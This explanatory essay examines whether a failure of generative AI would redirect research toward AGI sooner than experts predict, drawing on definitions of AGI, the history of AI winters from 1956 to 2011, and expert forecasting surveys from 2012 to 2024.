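# Whether a failure of generative AI would redirect AI research, and whether AGI is closer than experts estimate

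## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree by decades about when anyone will build it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, much of the disagreement has centered on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image makers, in which the leading AI companies have invested most of their money. Some skeptics think generative AI will fail and conclude that AGI is a long way off. Others accept that it may fail but argue that researchers would then turn to other methods, one of which could produce AGI earlier than many experts expect.

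Generative AI refers to systems trained to produce content such as text, images or computer code. The most important are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called the model's parameters. Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then to follow instructions, reason and act. Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the method much the same.

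A paradigm is a family of methods that most of the field builds on. Paradigms are nested, so "a new paradigm" can mean a modest change or an enormous one. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander arranges the ancestry of today's chatbots as a tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning (networks with many layers) from about 2010, and the transformer, the network design that most LLMs use, from 2017. Anyone who says AGI needs a new paradigm should also say how far back on that tree the new paradigm would branch off. By Alexander's account, the computer scientist Yann LeCun would abandon LLMs but may well stay within deep learning, while Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, expects to combine deep learning with something else.

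A plateau is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in what a paradigm gains from more resources. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, used the word in the title of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* and then apologized for it. He points out that a chess engine would stay at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, even though its chess could keep improving. LLMs might likewise get better every year at what they do and still never become AGI. Companies would react differently to that than to models that stopped improving.

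### The argument, premise by premise

1. Generative AI stalls short of AGI.
2. Researchers, computing power and money stay in the field.
3. They move to other approaches.
4. One of those approaches produces AGI within a stated time.

Therefore AGI comes sooner than it would on the view of experts who equate a stall with a long delay.

The conclusion does not imply that AGI would arrive sooner with a stall than without one. It also does not count against experts whose estimated dates already allow for new methods. For the other experts, the conclusion follows only if the time stated in premise 4 is shorter than the delay they expect.

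Premise 1 is false if LLMs reach AGI themselves, or if they keep improving without ever getting there, like the chess engine. In the second case, the rest of the argument may never apply, because Alexander himself expects the big labs to leave new paradigms alone for as long as scaling works. It could also be unclear whether the premise is true. A commenter on Byrnes's later essay *Foom & Doom 1* guessed that AGI would look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM", which one person could count as a success for LLMs and another as a new paradigm.

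By December 2026 premise 1 had not come true, because generative AI was still improving. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. It also reports that a stronger unreleased model had produced a proposed solution to a famous open problem in mathematics.

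The stall is still a serious possibility. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* outlines four plausible scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, according to the organization's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* (2026).

Premise 2 fails if a stall drives investors away. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank CFG, describes a similar scenario in which models run short of data, US investment stalls, and by 2027 the frontier has shifted to smaller, cheaper models that people run locally. The damage would depend on how much computing power AGI needs. Alexander's version of the argument relies on the big labs, which could quickly redirect the computing power they have built up for LLMs to a promising new method. Byrnes hardly needs premise 2. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that something like one consumer gaming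 chip would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch, so a few researchers working with toy models could continue through any crash. His position is extreme and rests on contested opinions about what the brain computes.

The CFG scenario also shows how premise 3 can fail while many people still work on AI, since they may focus on making existing models cheaper and more useful. The best alternative does not automatically attract money and attention either. Byrnes expects any new paradigm to struggle for both until it can do things that LLMs cannot.

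On the other side, AI researcher François Chollet thinks LLMs have held the field back. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* quotes him as saying that OpenAI set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years". He blames LLMs for absorbing the field's attention and OpenAI for ending the open publication of leading research. His estimate of the delay is an impression, but if he is right, a failure of LLMs would free a lot of talent, though it would not necessarily get the labs publishing again. The ARC Prize, the contest behind the puzzles mentioned above, tried to shift research without waiting for a failure. In 2024 it offered $500,000 for a system that solved 85% of its tasks, with the stated aim of steering researchers toward other architectures.

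Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. It needs a date, since "something else will work eventually" is compatible with any forecast. One reader of Byrnes's essay saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years of LLMs fizzling out. This reader noted that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Another reader replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the search. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 at the time. The reader expected that to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let more people experiment at that scale. But this second reader also thought such reasons alone should not raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

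A good idea also takes time to develop. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes a May 2025 New York Times article in which many scientists say that AGI needs a new idea. The Times adds that the idea "could arrive tomorrow", but that the industry would then need years to develop it. Alexander, who gives an advance as big as the LLM a 25% chance within three years, disputes that development would take years. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says the labs spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again.

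### Three claims that people run together

Writers often treat three separate claims as one: that scaling LLMs will not reach AGI, that AGI is far off, and that experts' dates for AGI are too late. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists together that most AI experts doubt scaling will be enough, that the missing breakthroughs could take many decades, and that most experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) give dates closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10. The post uses these late dates as evidence, although they are what is in dispute in the argument above.

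If LLMs fail, it does not follow that AGI is far off. That conclusion also requires the premise that no other approach will produce AGI soon. Byrnes holds two views that are consistent, though both may be wrong: LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", and AGI will come from another paradigm in "probably 5–25 years".

Still, the failure of LLMs would be *evidence* that AGI will take longer. As the skeptical commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out, many people came to expect AGI soon mainly because LLMs succeeded, so if LLMs fail, those people should expect it later. How much later depends on premises 2 to 4.

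Whether experts' dates are too late is a separate question, because it depends on what dates they gave. If they said 2090 and a new method produces AGI in 2050, then LLMs failed and AGI was fairly far off, but the experts' date was still too late. Their date would also be too late if LLMs produced AGI before 2090, but not for the reason the redirection argument gives.

### Where the term "AGI" came from, and why nobody agrees on it

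Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he was preparing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years afterwards that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and security.

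In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to researchers who felt that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while building systems for single tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else.

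A common ambition did not produce a common definition. Two of the best-known ones pull in different directions:

- OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult.

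Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition into a score by testing ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, with each counting for a tenth of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The test deliberately leaves out specialized professional knowledge, so a machine could pass it and still be unable to work as a patent lawyer. Conversely, a system that couldn't store long-term memories but kept excellent notes might outperform people at most paid work, and would then be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Hendrycks's. The definitions also differ on autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires it, whereas *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the well-educated-adult standard leaves open whether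 answering prompts is enough.

Other definitions differ even more. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that leaked OpenAI documents defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead of comparing it with humans.

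Because the term is vague, people disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), found researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came with the first LLMs, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, thought it still lacked a creative spark. Premise 1 is already false if Agüera y Arcas is right about what the term means, but the question remains open if AGI means skilled human performance across nearly all cognitive work.

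### How to read a forecast

Forecasts of AGI usually reach the public as a single year, but behind the year there is a spread of probabilities. Suppose an invented forecaster gives these chances for when AGI first arrives, with nothing before 2030 to keep the sums easy:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 30% | 30% |
| 2040s | 20% | 50% |
| 2050s | 10% | 60% |
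| 2060s | 10% | 70% |
| 2070s | 5% | 75% |
| 2080s and 2090s | 5% | 80% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | 100% |

Her *median* is the date by which the running total reaches 50%, the end of 2049. Her *mode*, the most likely period, is the 2030s. So she can say without contradiction that the 2030s are the most likely decade for AGI and that it will probably not arrive then. The *quartiles* are the dates at which the total reaches 25% and 75%. If she spreads each period's chance evenly over its years, they fall in 2038 and at the end of 2079, a spread of about four decades that the median alone does not show.

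Now suppose someone asks her for a *conditional* forecast of when AGI will arrive, assuming that it arrives before 2100. She drops the last row and divides the other chances by 0.8 so that they again add up to 100%. Her median moves to the end of 2044 and her upper quartile to the end of 2059, though she has not changed her mind. Comparing her conditional median with another person's unconditional one can therefore suggest a disagreement that does not exist.

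A stall can be a condition too. Suppose she gives a stall a 50% chance, and gives AGI by the end of 2049 a 70% chance without a stall and a 30% chance with one. Half of 70 plus half of 30 makes 50%, the figure in the table. The redirection argument is only about the 30%. If premises 2 to 4 persuaded her to raise it to 50%, her overall chance would rise to 60% and her median would move earlier into the 2040s. If she instead kept the 30% but saw LLMs continue to improve and cut the chance of a stall from 50% to 20%, her overall chance would rise to 62%, slightly more than the 60% in the first case, without any change in her view of redirection.

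## How AI research responded to earlier failures, 1956 to 2011

AI researchers lost faith in a leading method several times before 2012. These episodes are the main historical evidence on premises 2 to 4 of the argument, because they show whether people and money stayed in AI after a failure, where they went, and how long the next approach took to work. The term "AI winter" covers both redirection, where researchers stay in the field and change methods, and withdrawal, where funders stop paying and people leave, but only redirection supports the argument.

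### What the founders promised

Research under the name "artificial intelligence" began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, gave a speech he had written with Allen Newell, published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the speech.

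In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage leaves people with rough physical work and face-to-face services. But Simon was describing a division of labor in which people keep the jobs where machines have the smallest advantage, which is compatible with machines that can do everything. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), quotes a broader claim from the same year, in which Simon expected the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

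Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI lab at MIT, made vaguer forecasts. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. His best-known forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

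These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, of whom 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in a computer within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, and by most definitions the group that expected it to take more than 50 years was right. Most of the early experts who were wrong expected AI too soon. Under the redirection argument, today's experts are making the opposite error and expect it too late.

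### The perceptron

Simon, Newell and Minsky all favored symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The main alternative was the perceptron, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed with money from the US Navy. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, which had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. It learned to classify images by changing the weights as it saw examples.

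All the learning took place in a single layer of connections. An output unit in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes AND, because the total exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. But no weights and threshold will make it compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

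| Inputs | Correct output | What a single layer needs | Total with a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

The two middle rows require *a* + *b* to be greater than 2*t*. The top row requires *t* to be at least 0, so 2*t* is at least *t*, and *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. But the bottom row requires *a* + *b* to be at most *t*.

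The last column shows a solution, using an example from Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). A "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With a threshold of 0.5, the output is correct in all four cases.

Researchers knew this at the time but did not know how to train such a network. Rosenblatt had proved that a single-layer perceptron would learn, after a finite number of corrections, any classification that its weights could express. Nobody had an equally reliable rule for networks with adjustable weights on both sides of a hidden layer. When the output was wrong, researchers could not tell which weights to change.

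Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* is usually said to have ended neural network research. Minsky later said of the thousands of papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those". He and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron could not efficiently determine whether a figure was in one piece, or whether the number of active points in an image was odd or even. XOR is the two-point version of the odd-or-even problem. To solve it for larger images, at least one unit has to receive every point, which defeats the purpose of combining small local observations. About networks with more layers, the book offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement".

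Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the retreat came before the book. A 1961 review article had already used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Bernard Widrow said his group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with several layers. By the mid-1960s he was turning to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to clean up a signal. Around the same time, the neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was running out of money and ideas, and switched to symbolic AI and robotics.

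Rosenblatt continued his research on small budgets until his death in 1971. A former Navy research official told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered Minsky and Papert in 1970, when few people in AI were still listening. He pointed out that people also cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as only a first step.

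Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) attributes the verdict against all neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had the money and the authority. He argues persuasively that the theorems in *Perceptrons* did not justify that verdict. But his sociological approach rules out technical superiority as an explanation from the start, and his own interviews suggest a simple technical reason for the decline. Widrow and the SRI group left neural network research because they could not train the networks they needed.

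The perceptron episode mostly redirected researchers, and some of them soon succeeded in their new work. Widrow's group published work on a successful adaptive antenna in 1967, and his learning rule was later used in modems and telephone echo cancellers. But these successes were in telecommunications, so AI lost a strong group. The SRI researchers stayed in AI but joined an approach that soon had problems of its own.

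### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of the country's university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his review, which took him two months, and replies from other researchers. He divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly building robots. He thought the first two had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He found the bridge work even more disappointing and saw no good reason for doing it.

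One technical problem was combinatorial explosion, which Lighthill blamed for the disappointing results in automatic theorem proving. If a program has ten options at every step of a proof, finding a 10-step proof means searching 10 billion possibilities, and a computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Simon's early programs had worked on problems small enough to avoid this.

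Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further and says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing funding from Donald Michie's AI lab in Edinburgh. A dispute about one lab was therefore part of the cause of the British cuts, so they are weak evidence that funders withdraw whenever a method fails.

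Even so, the government did cut funding. Histories cited by Muehlhauser say that it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The council's confidence did not recover for almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new money under the Alvey program, a national computing initiative. That year, Lighthill insisted that his report had usefully redirected AI research and helped it flourish at Edinburgh, but he was defending his own work.

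The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after a damning review in 1966. Congress then restricted military funding for research without a military purpose. Olazaran dates this to the 1970 defense budget, and Haigh dates the rule for ARPA to 1973. The restriction applied to all of science, so again the failure of AI methods was only part of the reason AI lost funding. AI was hurt badly because a few labs, especially at MIT and Stanford, had relied on large ARPA grants with few conditions.

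Outside those labs, Haigh finds no winter at all. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society:

| Year | Members of SIGART |
|---|---|
| 1969 | about 600 |
| 1973 | 1,241 |
| mid-1978 | 3,500 |

The interest group's membership nearly tripled during the first AI winter, while its parent society grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978. Joining an interest group takes little effort, and the figures do not show how much research the members did, but they make it unlikely that people abandoned the field.

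The researchers who stayed gave up looking for one powerful reasoning procedure and concentrated on storing knowledge about particular subjects. This approach worked, at least commercially, by the early 1980s, less than ten years after Lighthill's report. But the researchers had also lowered their aim. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and a large collection of forecasts contains only three published between 1971 and 1992. A redirection can therefore keep AI research healthy while moving it away from AGI.

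### Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

An expert system applies a set of if-then rules to a narrow problem, such as diagnosing blood infections. Knowledge engineers interviewed human experts and turned their answers into rules. They tested the rules on known cases, traced each mistake to a rule, and asked the expert to correct it. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to each case. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading advocate, claimed that a few hundred good rules could match a professional.

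The most famous commercial example was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' requirements into working configurations. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC estimated that it and a sister program saved over $40 million a year. Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $850 million plan to build intelligent computers. The boom grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a standard AI textbook cited by Muehlhauser. Its promise was much more modest than Simon's, since companies were buying expertise on narrow subjects and hardly anyone was forecasting AGI.

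Expert systems were brittle because they lacked the common sense to handle cases that did not fit their rules, and they did not learn. For every new product or exception, somebody had to write new rules and check that they did not break the old ones. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. Most companies could not afford this, and a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives a different cause, that expert systems needed specialized hardware, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers. Both explanations could be true, but only the maintenance problem was a failure of the method itself.

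Doug Lenat tried to solve the problem with more knowledge. His Cyc project, started in 1983, aimed to write down common sense by hand until the system knew enough to learn the rest by reading. He estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc had 24.5 million rules by 2017, and IEEE Spectrum judged that it was still nowhere near general intelligence.

Some researchers anticipated the crash. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the startups failed, the money disappeared and everybody hurriedly renamed their research projects. Some of his colleagues already called this scenario the "AI Winter". At the end of 1987, DARPA (formerly ARPA) abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle, and it later moved its computing money to high-performance numerical computing. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest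 point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

This was the clearest case of withdrawal, but it was partial. Haigh found no sign that established AI professors left in large numbers. The damage fell on startups, corporate AI groups, and the grants that supported students and postdocs. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. McDermott was also right about the renaming. Companies sold rule-based software as "business logic", and many researchers preferred labels such as "machine learning". Any count of work labeled AI therefore overstates the withdrawal.

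The researchers who remained were freer to try other things. Judea Pearl, who had been an expert on search, published a book in 1988 on networks that update degrees of belief as evidence arrives, and probability soon became central to AI. Others built insect-like robots or bred programs by simulated evolution. Some saw artificial life, the study of self-reproducing programs, as a third main branch of AI, but it died out.

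The most successful alternative for language had been under way at IBM since the 1970s, though IBM did not consider it AI. Fred Jelinek's group estimated from large amounts of text how likely one word was to follow another, and used those odds, rather than hand-written rules of English, to guess what a speaker had said. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language research, and by the end of the decade home computers were using them to transcribe continuous speech.

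### How neural networks survived

By the 1970s, only a few scattered researchers still worked on neural networks. Olazaran's list includes Geoffrey Hinton, Teuvo Kohonen and David Willshaw in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Many of them worked on psychology or the brain, where the opinions of AI researchers mattered less. Lighthill's report, though hostile to robotics, had supported computer models of the nervous system. AI students heard almost nothing about neural network research. A standard 1983 textbook dismissed learning in random networks in two sentences, and the main competing textbook did not mention neural networks at all.

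The missing training rule became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation in Nature. Backpropagation works as follows:

1. The network processes an example and produces an output.
2. The program measures how far the output is from the correct answer.
3. Starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time, it calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error.
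4. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example.

Backpropagation needs units that respond gradually. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, which gave the program no guidance. With gradual units, a network can learn to use hidden units, including the one that solves XOR.

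Backpropagation did not dominate AI for another quarter of a century. Bell Labs began using neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and its technology went into commercial check-reading machines in 1996. Haigh explains that backpropagation needed far more computing power and training data than were available for most problems. Olazaran quotes a 1987 estimate that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. If that rate continued, the same money bought more than 100,000 times as much computing in 2012 as in 1986.

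In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students began a summer project at Microsoft, and within months they matched a speech recognition system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify what is in photographs. AlexNet easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years. It ran on graphics chips, which provided cheap parallel computing, learned from a very large set of labeled pictures, and used better network designs that Hinton and others had developed since 1986.

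Neural network researchers took about 25 years to get from a known problem to a widely known training rule, and neural networks took another 26 to become dominant. More people and money in the 1970s might have shortened the first period, but they would have done less to shorten the second, because the researchers did not control the price of computing. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, anticipated this slow progress in 1963. He called the neural approach important, with "a long-range future", but expected little that was spectacular within a decade or two.

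### How scientific fields change direction

Neural networks returned largely through people outside the leading AI labs. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton built his group in Toronto. Research on other sciences suggests that this is common. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist's death, their collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

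The study suggests that the leaders of a field can keep newcomers away even when they have good ideas. If LLM researchers have similar influence today, a visible failure of LLMs might open the field to others. But a leader's death doesn't change how well the method works, and a stall in LLM progress could leave every leader in place. Leaders' influence over jobs and textbooks also lasts. Olazaran draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that textbooks rewrite a science's past so that the winning view looks inevitable. The AI textbooks of the 1980s fit that description, and the generation that learned from them had hardly heard of neural networks.

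In all these episodes, the next method already existed when the old one failed. Symbolic AI was about ten years old when Widrow gave up on multilayer networks. Feigenbaum started his work on expert systems in the late 1960s, before Lighthill's report. Jelinek's statistical methods and backpropagation both came before the crash of the late 1980s. If the pattern holds, the successor to LLMs probably already exists, and premise 4 depends more on how mature today's alternatives are than on how fast researchers can invent new ones.

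The wait for useful results ranged from less than ten years, for expert systems after the Lighthill report, to about 25, for neural networks after the crash of the late 1980s. None of these methods reached AGI, so the delays cannot be used to forecast it. The cases are also few, and they overlap. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) points out that AI insiders wrote most of the histories, usually from an American perspective. Insiders are more likely to remember the alternatives that succeeded than those that did not, such as artificial life, which makes redirection look more reliable than it was.

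The longest delay may also be a poor guide to the next one. Neural networks had to wait for computing power, and the labs now own enormous amounts of it, so Alexander expects a new method to develop quickly. That follows only if computing power is what the new method lacks. Widrow had a working computer and a clear idea of the network he wanted, but he lacked a training rule, which researchers took another two decades to find.

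## What AI researchers predicted in surveys, 2012 to 2024

Before 2012, most well-known forecasts of human-level AI came from a few prominent people. Since then, several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of specialists. The claim that AGI will arrive sooner than experts expect depends heavily on the dates these specialists gave, and those dates depend on how the question was worded. In the largest survey up to 2023, researchers asked about tasks gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outdo people at all work by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2116.

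### Müller and Bostrom, 2012 and 2013

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups and reported the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption.

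| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Over 40% of the respondents were people who attended a conference on AGI, and they presumably think it is worth working on. The overall date of 2040 therefore depends partly on their answers. But the groups' dates differ by only ten years, which is small compared with the differences that question wording produced in later surveys.

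Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, ahead of neural networks, and about a third chose methods that were then completely unknown. At least some respondents had therefore already allowed for a new paradigm in their dates, so the redirection argument is no reason to move those dates earlier.

### The AI Impacts surveys

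AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of these surveys. It surveyed researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and at six venues in 2023. It kept the questions almost identical, so the results are comparable. In *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warns against adding a 2019 survey by another team to the series, because that team changed the definitions.

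The AI Impacts survey's main milestone is also called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the bar is much higher than Müller and Bostrom's. It is met when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and AI Impacts' 2061 are forecasts for different milestones, so the later date doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic.

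Other respondents, chosen at random, got a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. FAOL is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning machines could do any job better than people and at lower cost. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility also apply.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
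| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey. In 2023, the 1,714 people who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 10% chance by 2027. The 774 who answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) gave it a 10% chance by 2037.

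AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the report in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 took part and that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

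HLMI is a harder target than AGI because "every task" includes physical ones, while AGI covers only cognitive work. The 2023 survey also included separate questions about folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house. Someone who expects AGI in 2037 and good robots ten years later agrees with the 2047 date for HLMI. Some of the gap between optimistic AGI forecasts and the survey therefore exists because people are forecasting different things.

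The HLMI question also includes the condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents may have thought this ruled out only wars and similar disasters. But if they thought it also ruled out a crash that drove money and people out of AI, their dates don't account for the case in which premise 2 of the redirection argument fails.

The predicted HLMI date barely moved in the six years to 2022, although deep learning improved enormously. Researchers had if anything become more cautious about individual tasks, giving later dates in the later surveys for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had included since 2016. The predicted HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT came out.

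That drop gives a rough idea of how much the success of LLMs changed researchers' forecasts. If LLMs stalled and researchers simply undid the revision, the date for HLMI would go back to about 2060. The new date might be even later, because the 2022 respondents had seen earlier LLMs and presumably expected something from them, and a stall would disappoint them. But they could not have counted on the computing power and talent that the labs have since assembled, some of which would be available for other methods and might bring the date forward.

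### Why HLMI and FAOL are so far apart

In all three surveys, researchers predicted that FAOL would arrive more than 60 years after HLMI, even though the two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large, complicated task. Either way, once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, at least if nothing is lost when the tasks are combined. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

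Different people answered the two questions, so the difference in answers doesn't mean that any one respondent was inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should hold much the same views about AI, and the difference must come from the questions.

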